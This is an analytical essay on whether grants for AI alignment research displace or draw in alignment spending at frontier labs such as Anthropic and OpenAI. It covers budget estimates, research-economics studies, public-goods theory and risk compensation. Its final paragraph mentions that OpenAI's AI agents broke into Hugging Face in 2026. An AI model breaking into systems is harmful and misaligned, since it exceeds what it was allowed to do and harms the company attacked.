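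Anthropic's rate of spending is rising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the third-quarter loss to extra computing capacity bought at short notice. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

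OpenAI probably spends more than Anthropic, but its figures are less detailed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's total 2025 costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that reached the press. The compute figures include the cost of serving customers. If OpenAI, like Anthropic, devotes two-thirds of its compute to research and internal use, it would spend about $33 billion on compute for those purposes in 2026.

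Together, the two labs would then spend about $45 billion on computing for research and development. Coefficient's $1 billion is 2% of that, and the $1.8 billion from all funders is 4%. Including salaries, or spending by Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, would lower both percentages.

Coefficient's commitments have almost tripled, but the labs' spending has grown about as fast. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. With OpenAI's $16 billion, the total was $23.3 billion, and Coefficient's $351 million was 1.5% of that. For 2026, Anthropic's first-half rate and Brockman's figure add up to about $68 billion, and Coefficient's $1 billion is again 1.5% of the total.

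### What a lab might spend on alignment

No frontier lab publishes its alignment budget, but Anthropic has disclosed enough for a rough estimate. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a set of measures that includes the allocation of compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

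Six percent of $11.9 billion is about $710 million a year, which may be too high for three reasons. First, the $11.9 billion includes internal uses of Claude that may not count as AI research, and it may also include large training runs that Anthropic left out of the 6% calculation. Second, safety is a broader category than alignment, since it can include preventing customers from misusing a model. Third, one week may not be typical. If only half of the $11.9 billion counts, and only half of the safety work is alignment, the compute figure drops to about $180 million.

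Lab spending also includes staff. According to Mint, Anthropic's revenue per employee over the last 12 months was $6.6 million. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and perhaps $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about 5,300 employees. The number who work on alignment is a guess. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested in March that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. If between 2% and 6% of Anthropic's employees, or roughly 110 to 320 people, do alignment research, and each costs $1 million a year including shares and overheads, they would add $110 million to $320 million a year.

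The resulting range for Anthropic is about $0.3 billion to $1 billion a year. Different assumptions about pay or the 6% could move either end by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Counting publications doesn't narrow the estimate much. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But readers pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A lab could therefore publish mostly safety work while spending very little on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track research spending and researchers' time. Publishing those figures by type of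 research would settle the question much better than counting papers.

| $1 billion of grants compared with | Amount per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| An illustrative lab budget | $50bn | 2% |
| Research compute at Anthropic and OpenAI (estimate) | $45bn | 2% |
| Research compute at Anthropic alone (estimate) | $11.9bn | 8% |
| Alignment spending at Anthropic (estimate) | $0.3bn to $1bn | 100% to 330% |

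The last row overstates the grants because it treats the whole $1 billion as alignment research done in one year. If half of it pays for alignment research, and the grantees spend that half over two years, the annual amount is $250 million. That is between a quarter and four-fifths of Anthropic's estimated alignment spending. Even the low end is more than ten times the 2% from the comparison with total budgets.

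Outside funding would be a smaller share of the combined spending of several labs. If OpenAI spends between 1% and 6% of its estimated $33 billion on alignment, it and Anthropic together spend $0.6 billion to $3 billion, and $250 million is between 8% and 40% of that total. The 1% and 6% are assumptions, because OpenAI has disclosed nothing comparable to Anthropic's sample week.

### Whether the ratio changes the response

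In the standard model of a firm's research decision, spending depends on the returns on the firm's projects and its cost of capital, not on the ratio of grants to its budget. A cheap discovery could change the returns on many more projects than an expensive programme, which might change none. The 2% figure is therefore not by itself a reason to dismiss crowding in.

The ratio affects how large a response is believable, and it depends on whether grants are compared with a lab's total budget or its alignment budget. Sussex and colleagues found that an extra £1 of government and charity money was associated with roughly an extra £1 from drug companies. To match $1 billion of grants in the same way, a lab with a $50 billion budget would have to increase it by 2%. That increase would be hard to notice, given that Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of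 a year earlier. But if the lab had to spend the extra $1 billion on alignment, it might have to double its alignment budget, which would be very ambitious.

The British charity results, with their elasticity of 0.21, show what goes wrong when the two are confused. Coefficient's increase from $351 million to $1 billion multiplies its commitments by 2.85, so private spending would be multiplied by

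2.85<sup>0.21</sup> ≈ 1.25

Applied to a $50 billion budget, the elasticity implies an increase of a quarter, or about $12 billion. That is $19 for each extra dollar of grants, which is absurd. Applied to an alignment budget of $1 billion, it implies an increase of about $250 million, or 38 cents per extra dollar of grants. This second result is at least possible, although the British data don't show whether labs behave like drug companies.

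Guellec and van Pottelsberghe (2000), in *The Impact of Public R&D Expenditure on Business R&D*, studied 17 OECD countries over about two decades. They found that government funding of research in firms stimulated the firms' own research spending. The effect grew as the subsidy rose to about 10% of business research, then weakened above that level.

The money in Guellec and van Pottelsberghe's curve went to firms. A heavily subsidised firm can use the next dollar for a project it would have funded anyway, but a lab cannot do this with a grant to somebody else. The lab can still drop a project that a grantee has taken up, though it cannot cut more alignment work than it does. The curve therefore doesn't show that alignment grants would be on the rising part at 2% or far beyond the peak at 100%, and its 10% threshold gives no guidance on the best size for an alignment programme.

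Another of their results is closer to the alignment case. Civilian research in universities and government laboratories had no clear effect on business research spending, while defence research there crowded out that spending. These are national totals, which could hide a strong effect in a field such as medicine. Even so, they count against assuming that any outside research programme of the right size will draw in company money.

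A lab's total budget also matters because it affects whether the lab could expand its alignment research. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash in June 2026, according to Mint, so it could have afforded to match every alignment grant in the world. Computing power is scarcer. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customers want more compute than the company has, and calculates that its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Each chip that Anthropic assigns to alignment therefore costs it more in lost business than before, and a grantee's result has to be useful enough to justify that loss.

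### Competition for researchers

The ratio matters most directly for pay. David and Hall's short-run model, in which the number of researchers is fixed, shows why a small funder hardly affects it. Suppose that labs spend a fixed sum *K* on researchers, so that they hire fewer when pay goes up. Outside funders spend *G*, and there are *L* researchers in all. Since all the money goes to the researchers, each earns

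*w* = (*K* + *G*) / *L*

If outside funders provide 2% of the money and then double their spending, pay rises by 2% and the labs lose about 2% of their researchers. If outside funders provide half the money and double their spending, pay rises by 50% and the labs lose a third of their researchers.

How much outside grants raise researchers' pay depends on how many people can do alignment work. If any good machine-learning researcher can move into alignment, outside funders are competing with the labs' enormous total budgets and have little effect on pay. If only a few hundred people have the right skills, grants should be compared with alignment spending alone, and tripling them could greatly raise pay for the same people. Alignment is probably somewhere between these cases, with some skills easier to find than others.

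Goolsbee's 1998 study suggests that such specialisation matters. He found that US government research spending raised pay most for the scientists its programmes particularly needed, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers in defence-related fields. Firms without government contracts had to pay more too. Goolsbee concluded that ignoring the rise in pay could make research policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. The estimate would not apply unchanged to alignment, because most of the spending he studied went to salaries, while alignment groups also spend heavily on compute.

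Outside funders are far too small to affect the price of compute, but the labs' demand raises that price and makes grantees' research more expensive. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

Something similar may be happening with pay. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for top talent. Epoch AI reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers enormous pay packages in 2025. Some salaries in Manifund's November listings were far lower. Schmidt Sciences offered $160,000 for a fellowship whose priority subjects include alignment, and the organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered engineers $250,000 to $350,000. This evidence doesn't show whether grants have raised alignment researchers'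 pay, but it does suggest that some of the growth in grants will be spent matching the labs' offers, so tripling the money would buy less than triple the research.

Coefficient also wants to attract people from the labs directly. It believes that many people, especially at frontier AI companies, could achieve more by starting their own projects, and in September 2026 it opened a programme, Project Tailwind, to find and fund such founders. If an alignment researcher leaves a lab to start a non-profit, the lab does less alignment research and the non-profit does more. The total rises only if the researcher gets more done outside or the lab hires a replacement. If the founder had been making models more powerful instead, all of the new alignment work adds to the total, because the lab's alignment team is unchanged.

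Training new people avoids this trade-off because it increases *L* in the formula. BlueDot Impact gives career transition grants to people who want to work full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. By 1 November 2026 it had made 95 grants worth about $5.7 million, or roughly $59,000 each. Some recipients will choose biosecurity or policy, and others will need years of experience before a lab would compete to hire them.

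## Can labs profit from alignment results as drug firms profit from medical science?

A lab with plenty of cash still needs a reason to build on outside alignment research. Drug companies have a reason to build on medical science because the public work usually stops well short of a product. The NIH spends about a third of its money on clinical research and most of the rest on basic research into how the body and its diseases work. Grant holders publish their results, which any company can read. But turning a paper on how a protein drives a cancer into a drug takes much more work. A company that pays for that work and finds a molecule that treats the cancer can patent it. Competitors can use the same paper to look for other molecules, but they cannot sell the patented one until the patent expires.

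Azoulay and colleagues call patents the main way drug and biotechnology companies profit from their research. Most other industries rely on patents less. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing and found that companies typically combine patents with secrecy, a head start over competitors, and strengths in marketing and manufacturing. They generally reported relying more on secrecy and a head start than on patents.

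Protection matters because it affects how strongly a company responds to useful science. A company's expected profit from a follow-up project is

*p* × *s* × *V* − *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success would be worth to everyone, *s* is the share of that value the company captures and *C* is the cost. Take an invented drug that would be worth $10 billion and cost $200 million to develop, and suppose the company would capture 30% of its value. With a 5% chance of success, the company expects to earn $150 million, so it doesn't go ahead. If public research raises the chance to 10%, it expects $300 million and does.

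Now suppose the company would capture only 1% of the value. The same public research then raises its expected earnings from $5 million to $10 million. That gain is thirty times smaller than in the first case, and the company still won't spend $200 million.

### What protects an AI lab's investment

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, studied competition in AI in terms of appropriability, which is a company's ability to profit from its innovations, and complementary assets, which are the infrastructure and skills it needs to do so. They doubt that patents protect large AI models from imitation. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a free preprint in 2017. Much machine-learning research may also be too abstract to patent, and patent offices are slow compared with the field.

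Secrecy protects labs better. A lab can keep its weights, training data and fine-tuning methods secret. Some of its knowledge is also hard to copy because researchers acquire it by trial and error, much as newcomers to genetic engineering once had to learn through long apprenticeships with its pioneers. But employees change jobs, and files leak. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began accepting requests for access. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced were built on Llama or one of two models derived from it.

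It is hard to profit directly from a model that is given away. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about 4% of the money, according to figures in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* from Mozilla, which favours open models. Some of that gap may reflect lower prices.

Rivals can read a grantee's paper, but a lab can keep secret how it adapted the paper's method to its own model. The lab may then have a better product until its rivals catch up. Drug firms also build private products on public findings, but a rival lab that works out the adaptation independently is usually free to use it.

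Labs can also make money from reliability and trust. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj count safety work among the complementary assets because it may prove necessary to satisfy regulators and earn public trust, and they suggest that a record of such work would make a company more credible. However, customers can hardly tell whether a model would behave well in a rare emergency, though they can easily see whether it follows instructions. Labs also partly share a reputation, since a serious accident at one could put customers off the others.

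Regulatory approval could make a bigger difference. Drug companies pay for expensive trials because they cannot sell a drug without showing that it is safe and effective. If governments demanded similar evidence from AI labs, alignment research that no customer would pay for could still earn a return. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect that strict safety requirements would strengthen the leading companies, and point out that web services became more concentrated after Europe introduced its privacy rules. Outside research that made compliance cheaper would help the leading labs too, but reduce their advantage over smaller competitors.

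### Three kinds of alignment work

Training from human feedback is alignment research with an obvious market. People rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. This helps with tasks such as conversation, where nobody can write down a precise rule for a good answer. It also makes models more pleasant and useful to customers. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, which reportedly had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj. We can't tell from that number how much human feedback contributed, because people also came for the underlying model, the simple chat window and the free access.

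When outsiders improve this method, a lab's return on follow-up work should usually rise. The lab already has the raters and the computing power, so it can adapt the improvement to its own models and sell the result. A better model also attracts more users, and the lab learns from them. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj think it is too early to say whether this cycle will give large labs a lasting advantage.

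Training with human feedback is easy to copy, though. Within a month of the Llama leak, outside developers had produced versions of the model trained this way. If a grantee publishes a method that every lab can use unchanged, each lab has less to gain from developing an alternative. Labs will probably also concentrate on the parts of alignment that customers notice.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations, has much less certain commercial value. A lab might use it to find the cause of a fault or to reassure a hospital that wants to know why a model gave certain advice. But simple tests of the model's behaviour might satisfy customers at a lower cost.

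The effect of outside interpretability research on a lab's returns depends on what the grantee produces:

- A demonstration that a technique finds faults in a small model raises the lab's return on trying it on a large one. A lab that keeps its weights private also controls who can apply the technique to its models, which gives it some of the protection that a patent gives a drug company.
- A finished tool that works on any model raises the return on looking for faults but lowers the return on building another tool.
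- A convincing negative result lowers the return on that line of research, although both the lab and the funder may be glad to stop wasting money on it.

Other alignment research deals with risks that appear only in more capable systems. One example is research on how people could check the work of an AI that understands a subject far better than any human expert. Customers have little reason to pay for this now. If the research succeeds, most of the benefit will go to people outside the lab, including its rivals. The lab's share, *s*, is therefore close to the 1% in the invented example, and outside progress barely changes its commercial return.

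Labs may have other motives for this research. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj write that leading AI organisations tend to see safety investments as essential for both ethical reasons and their own long-term viability. A lab that cares about the benefit to everyone will count all of *V*, so a promising outside result could persuade it to do more. But if it only wants somebody to solve the problem, it might leave the work to the grantee. The lab's commercial return on the research would rise sharply if outside researchers showed that a risk thought to lie in the future already affected a product on sale.

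### Papers, people and inventions

These predictions rest on reasoning about incentives. In their 2023 study of public science, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues measured how companies responded to each of its three products, using data on 3,372 publicly traded US companies from 1986 to 2015. The researchers estimated how much relevant science was available to each company, whether or not the company used it:

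- For published knowledge, they counted papers from universities and other non-corporate institutions in the fields where the company had recently published.
- For trained people, they used a language-processing program to compare 771,023 American doctoral dissertations in the hard sciences with the company's patents, and added up the closest matches.
- For inventions, they counted university patents in the technologies where the company had recently patented.

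To correct for the Gleevec problem, the researchers predicted each agency's budget from the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees overseeing it, then worked out which companies' fields the agency funded. Agencies had larger budgets when their subcommittees were more evenly split between the parties, and when those subcommittees had more Democrats. An evenly split subcommittee may spend more because the majority has to bargain for votes.

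This correction reversed one of the results. In the uncorrected data, companies patented more when more university patents were available in their technologies, but in the corrected data they patented less. The table gives the approximate effect of a 1% increase in each product of public science, holding the other two constant.

| Company measure | 1% more published knowledge | 1% more trained people | 1% more university patents |
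|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | No clear effect | +0.34% | −0.26% |
| Scientific papers | No clear effect | +0.14% | −0.16% |
| Eminent scientists employed | +0.02% | +0.05% | −0.03% |
| Research spending | No clear effect | +0.23% | −0.20%, not quite statistically significant |

Arora and colleagues also present their results in a way that makes them look much larger. They report that a one-standard-deviation increase in university patents reduces a company's patents by 51%, and that the same increase in trained people raises them by 53%. But a standard deviation is almost twice the average for university patents and one and a half times the average for trained people. They also extended the effect in a straight line from the average company. Their logarithmic equation, applied directly, gives changes of about −25% and +38%. They used the same straight-line method to estimate that the growth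 of university patents and doctorates between 1986 and 2015 reduced company patenting by 1.5% a year on balance.

Under the measure of trained people, a company with more patents can match more dissertations, so part of the effect could come from companies that were already inventive. However, two other measures, based on a company's mix of technologies rather than its number of patents, gave effects on patenting that were about as large or larger.

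University inventions could reduce a company's own research in two ways. The company might buy an invention instead of developing its own, which should make the company more valuable, or a start-up might use the invention to compete with the company, which should make the company less valuable. Companies' stock-market value fell relative to their assets when more university patents were available, so Arora and colleagues think competition had the stronger effect.

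In alignment, a grant for theory or experiments mostly adds to published knowledge, while a doctoral fellowship adds to the supply of trained researchers. The estimates suggest that fellowships are more likely than these grants to increase a lab's research. But a lab could hire a researcher trained with an alignment funder's money and assign them to make models more powerful. This would count in the study as a gain in company research, though the funder would not get the alignment research it wanted.

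Grants for inventions are harder to compare. A grantee might found a start-up that sells software for monitoring AI systems, and a lab might then stop developing its own, similar to what happened with university patents. A free tool could also replace a lab's internal one, but the tool's makers would not compete for the lab's customers, so the lab has less to lose.

Frontier labs may not respond like average companies either. Arora and colleagues looked separately at companies in the top tenth for novel patents in a given year. These companies hardly reduced their patenting when university patents increased, and they benefited more from trained people than other companies did. Novel patents are part of total patents, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference. But the number of scientific papers the top companies published also fell less than half as much as it did at other companies.

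In another comparison, companies whose patents were especially valuable for their size did not respond to public science in a consistently different way from other companies. This is some evidence against the idea that a company's ability to profit from its inventions determines its response, but we can infer little from it about companies that rely on secrecy.

Arora and colleagues warn against applying findings from the life sciences to other industries. University patents did not reduce the number of scientific papers life science companies published, although the estimated effect on those companies' patents was still negative. Computing and software companies did not differ significantly from the study's comparison group in their response to university patents or university-trained people. If AI labs resemble other software companies more than drug companies, they may therefore respond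 to outside inventions by doing less research.

*Management Science* has since accepted the study, as Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026) reports. The published version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, describes the response to university papers as small on average but stronger in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier. It refers to the direct response at the time, so there may also be slower effects. The 2023 version cut the weight of older papers by 15% a year, so a ten-year-old paper counted a fifth as much as a new one. The NIH study followed patents over longer periods, which may help explain why it found more benefit from public science.

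### When rivals can read the same paper

Open publication could weaken a lab's incentive to build on alignment research because its rivals can use the same research. Azoulay and colleagues note that public research can make it cheaper for competitors to enter a market, which reduces what a company earns from its own research. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi (2023) found in *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* that companies on average gained little from using public science, especially in crowded technical fields.

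Arora and colleagues found, in a study of corporate publications, that companies do less research when rivals use it. That finding concerns a company's own research, whereas rivals can read a grantee's paper whatever the lab does. The lab's incentive to do follow-up work depends on whether it can keep that work private. If it has to publish the work to convince regulators or the public that its model is safe, its rivals will benefit from it too.

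Against this stands David and Hall's point that a company sometimes needs its own research to absorb other people's, which gives it a reason to hire more experts when outside research improves. Arora and colleagues include this possibility in their model. An invention costs

*w* × *φ*(*r*, *u*)

where *w* is inventors' pay and *φ* is the amount of work each invention takes. That amount falls when the company does more research of its own, *r*, and when more public knowledge, *u*, is available. The important question is whether public knowledge makes the company's own research more useful or less.

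Suppose an in-house research team would reduce the cost of an invention from $10 million to $9 million. Outside researchers then publish results that only experts can apply. Without a team, the cost falls to $9.5 million, but with a team it falls to $6 million. The team now saves $3.5 million per invention instead of $1 million, so the company has a stronger reason to hire it. If the results are easy for anyone to apply, the cost might instead fall to $6 million without a team and $5.5 million with one, so the team saves only $0.5 million per invention. The team could still be worth hiring if the lower cost leads the company to make many more inventions.

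Published knowledge often seems hard to use without the people who understand it. Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) gives the example of the chef Thomas Keller, who published the French Laundry's recipes without putting his restaurant out of business. Hsu, Hsu and Zhou (2016), in *Industry University Collaboration*, found that companies with more university collaborations produced more and better patents. They attribute this to recruitment as well as knowledge.

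In-house research can also help a company act before its rivals. In their study of first-mover advantage, Arora and colleagues found that companies doing scientific research were more likely to be the first to use a piece of public science, and that first users gained more from it. Part of the gain came from broader patents, which would be less useful to an AI lab, but a lab could still benefit from being first if it kept its methods secret and released a better product before its rivals.

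The history of corporate research in the United States provides a counterexample. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues show in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that it emerged when American universities were behind the scientific frontier. Companies were making up for weak public science, which suggests that better outside research could sometimes reduce the need for in-house research. The 2023 study also found that companies barely increased their hiring of eminent scientists when more relevant papers were available.

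The hiring argument may be weaker still for frontier labs, because they already employ many people who can understand new AI research. Arora and colleagues report that companies' share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. Frontier labs' existing staff can read most alignment papers. A lab is more likely to need new people when a paper uses methods that nobody there knows well. A grant that also trains a student in those methods gives the lab someone to hire.

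## Could outside alignment work lead labs to do less?

A lab that did alignment research purely for profit would react to outside results much as a drug company reacts to medical science. But a lab may also want alignment problems solved for everyone's sake. Protection from an AI disaster is what economists call a public good, because everybody benefits from it, whoever pays. A lab that funds alignment research to help provide that protection resembles a donor, and donors sometimes give less when others give more.

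Drug companies rarely have this motive. A company looking for a cancer drug wants a product to sell and isn't trying to bring the world's cancer research up to some desired total, so it has no reason to stop just because the NIH has paid for more. Most energy companies also do research to sell something. The medical and energy studies therefore provide little evidence on whether labs would cut back as donors do.

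### When a lab gives like a donor

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that moving income between people who voluntarily fund a public good can leave the total they give unchanged. People in his model divide their income between private goods and one public good, and they care how much of the public good there is but not who pays for it. Suppose $10 moves from one giver to another. If the first gives $10 less and the second gives $10 more, the total given and everyone's private spending stay the same. Everyone had already chosen that combination, so nobody has a reason to change it. This holds even if the person who gained the money is far more generous than the person who lost it, provided that both were already giving and the one who lost the money had been giving at least $10.

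Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed in *On the private provision of public goods* that larger transfers do change the total, because they change who gives. Economists have since applied the theory to many subjects, including military alliances and open-source software (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*).

An alignment grant usually brings in new money instead of moving it between existing givers, so it does have some effect in this theory. Take an invented lab with 100 units to spend. It wants 80% of all resources, its own plus any outside safety money, to go to its own ends, such as better products, and 20% to go to safety. If outsiders give *G* units, the lab gives

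0.2 × (100 + *G*) − *G* = 20 − 0.8*G*

until that reaches zero.

| Outsiders give | Lab gives to safety | Total safety work | Lab spends on its own ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 12 | 22 | 88 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | 100 |

The first 10 outside units add only 2 units of safety work, because the lab moves 8 of its own units to other things. Once outsiders give 25 units, the lab has no safety work left to cut, and each further outside unit adds a full unit of it.

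The source of the money also matters. Suppose a government taxes the lab 10 units and spends them on outside alignment research. The lab has 90 units left, but total resources are still 100, so it still wants 20 units of safety work in total. It therefore cuts its own contribution to 10, and the total amount of safety work doesn't change. The University of Pisa's *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) explains that, in this simple model, government provision has an effect only if it completely replaces private giving. The same logic applies when labs pay into an outside fund themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with the UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund.

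Displacement is worse when several labs share the benefit. Suppose there are five labs like the one in the example, and *S* is the total amount of safety work. Each lab wants to spend four times *S* on its own ends, so it gives 100 − 4*S*. Adding up the five labs and the outsiders gives

*S* = *G* + 5 × (100 − 4*S*), so *S* = (500 + *G*) / 21

Without outside money, the five labs together provide 23.8 units, hardly more than the 20 that one lab would provide alone, because each relies on the others. If outsiders give 10 units, the total rises to just 24.3.

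### How closely outside work replaces the lab's own

These calculations assume that outside work and the lab's own work are perfect substitutes, meaning the lab values a unit of each equally. Suppose instead that the lab values outside work half as much as its own, because the outsiders study a somewhat different problem. The 10 outside units then count as 5, and the single lab cuts its contribution from 20 units to 16. Outsiders and the lab together do 26 units of work, compared with 22 under perfect substitution. But if the lab counts outside work at half value because it isn't very good, the funder should do the same, and the total is worth only 21.

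Outside work can also make the lab's own safety work more productive. Suppose grantees produce a free tool that doubles what each unit of the lab's safety spending achieves. A lab with the same preferences would still spend 20 units on safety, but would achieve what previously took 40. The tool causes no displacement because the lab has to spend its own money to benefit from it. A finished result that the lab can adopt as is would be more likely to replace the lab's own work.

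The University of Pisa notes describe two other reasons displacement may be incomplete. People may get satisfaction from the act of giving, which economists call "warm glow", or they may benefit more from their own contribution than from other people's. Both could apply to a lab. Its alignment team may want to be the one that solves the problem, and research on the lab's own models gives its staff experience they would not get from reading a grantee's paper.

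Alignment also comprises several different goods, and Warr notes that his analysis doesn't extend directly to cases where the same people pay for two or more public goods. A lab that cares about both interpretability and supervising very capable systems might respond to a grant for one by moving its researchers to the other, so that no alignment research is lost.

The theory also assumes that givers ignore their own effect on prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that Warr's result depends on this assumption, which is reasonable for a small donor but less so for a frontier lab that buys large amounts of computing power and expert labour. Barbieri and Malueg found that when givers have private information, a dollar of outside money can displace less than a dollar of their giving, exactly a dollar, or more. Labs keep most of their research plans and budgets private, so this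 finding makes their reaction hard to predict.

Experiments give the theory some support. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, the experimenters unexpectedly moved income between members of a group paying for a public good. As Warr predicted, the group's total contribution did not change, but individuals adjusted their giving by less than the theory implied. A lab's managers might also adjust by less than the theory implies, especially since they would first have to notice what outsiders were doing. But a lab might adjust more fully than people in an experiment, because it deals with much larger sums and has staff who plan its spending.

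### Safer methods and riskier releases

Outside alignment work could be less useful than it seems even if labs did not cut their own alignment work. A safer method may lead a lab to release a more powerful model, or to release one sooner, an effect called risk compensation. For example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many later studies found little or no such effect, but the evidence for it from NASCAR racing is stronger. The post suggests that training from human feedback may have had this effect in AI, since more reliable models may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

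An invented example shows how outside alignment work can raise or lower total risk. A lab can release a modest model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster or a powerful one with a 30% chance, and it chooses the modest one. Outside researchers then reduce the powerful model's risk to 15%. The lab finds this acceptable and releases the powerful model instead, so total risk rises from 5% to 15%. If the researchers had reduced the powerful model's risk to 3%, the lab would still have switched, but total risk would have fallen from 5% to 3%.

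*Notes on risk compensation* sets out a more general model, in which a lab chooses how far to push its AI while outsiders do all the safety work. This separates risk compensation from displacement, because the lab has no safety work to cut. The lab maximises

e<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup> × (*C* + *k*)

The first term is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which falls with capability and deployment (*C*) and rises with safety work (*S*). The second term is the value to the lab if there is no disaster, including the value of life without the AI (*k*). A disaster is counted as zero. When *S* is greater than *k*, the lab's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*.

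Suppose *k* is 10. With 20 units of safety work, the lab chooses *C* = 10, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is 61%. With 40 units, it chooses *C* = 30, and the chance falls to 47%. Doubling the safety work makes a disaster more likely, though the lab prefers the new situation because it gains so much if things go well. But if the lab cannot raise *C* above 10, the same 40 units raise the chance of avoiding a disaster to 78%. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show that the effect of extra safety work depends heavily on whether the lab has been keeping *C* lower than it could.

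Competition gives labs another reason to take risks. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model in which competing companies trade safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that, in this model, companies could use a safety breakthrough to lower risk while keeping the same performance, but each can also use it to increase performance and outcompete its rivals. This can cancel the whole gain in safety.

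In that model, safety improvements always reduce total risk if companies are already at a performance boundary, where going further would be prohibitively expensive. Alignment research may therefore be most useful when companies care little about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can. If companies are more careful, a small improvement may only encourage them to take more risk, and a large one may be needed to make the world safer. Total risk rises above its starting point only in an unlikely special case, where the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins.

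In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race between states in which a disaster would harm both sides. They found that if the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce overall risk. That level is lower for more hostile states, because they would take the risk anyway. Competing companies are less hostile than rival states, so a safety improvement may need to be larger to reliably reduce risk among them.

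More recent models also suggest that lower risk can encourage racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always makes artificial general intelligence arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. An outside grant that spares a lab some safety spending is a little like extra resources, so it might also speed up development.

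Whether this is a problem now depends on how much labs are holding back. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that there was little "meaningful restraint" in AI and that safety work was therefore simply good. The post's author largely agreed about the present but thought restraint could become more important. The exchange predates the incidents of 2026, which led labs to show more caution.

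Compensation also takes time. If a lab needs a year to build and release a more powerful model, the existing models are safer for that year. The post's author thinks compensation is usually only partial and recommends safety work that mainly helps with models a lab would release anyway. But labs have their own reasons to make those models safe, so a funder who avoids risk compensation this way may cause more displacement.

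### Do incidents and profits fix the level of safety?

A 2026 post on the same forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, makes the stronger claim that two forces tend to return safety work to a certain level, whatever outsiders do.

The first is commercial. Labs invest in safety to improve their brands and to avoid harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. They stop when another dollar spent on safety would earn the same as another dollar spent on making AI more capable. If outsiders do work that is commercially useful to a lab, the lab would have done it anyway, so the outsiders' impact is roughly zero. This implies a larger cut in the lab's own work than the theory of voluntary giving does. A lab with a fixed commercial target of 20 units would cut its own work to 10 if outsiders did 10, whereas the lab in the earlier example cut it to 12.

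The author doesn't think funders have made many mistakes by ignoring this effect so far, because until recently labs had little commercial reason to do work that bears on human survival. The author believes this changed after July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

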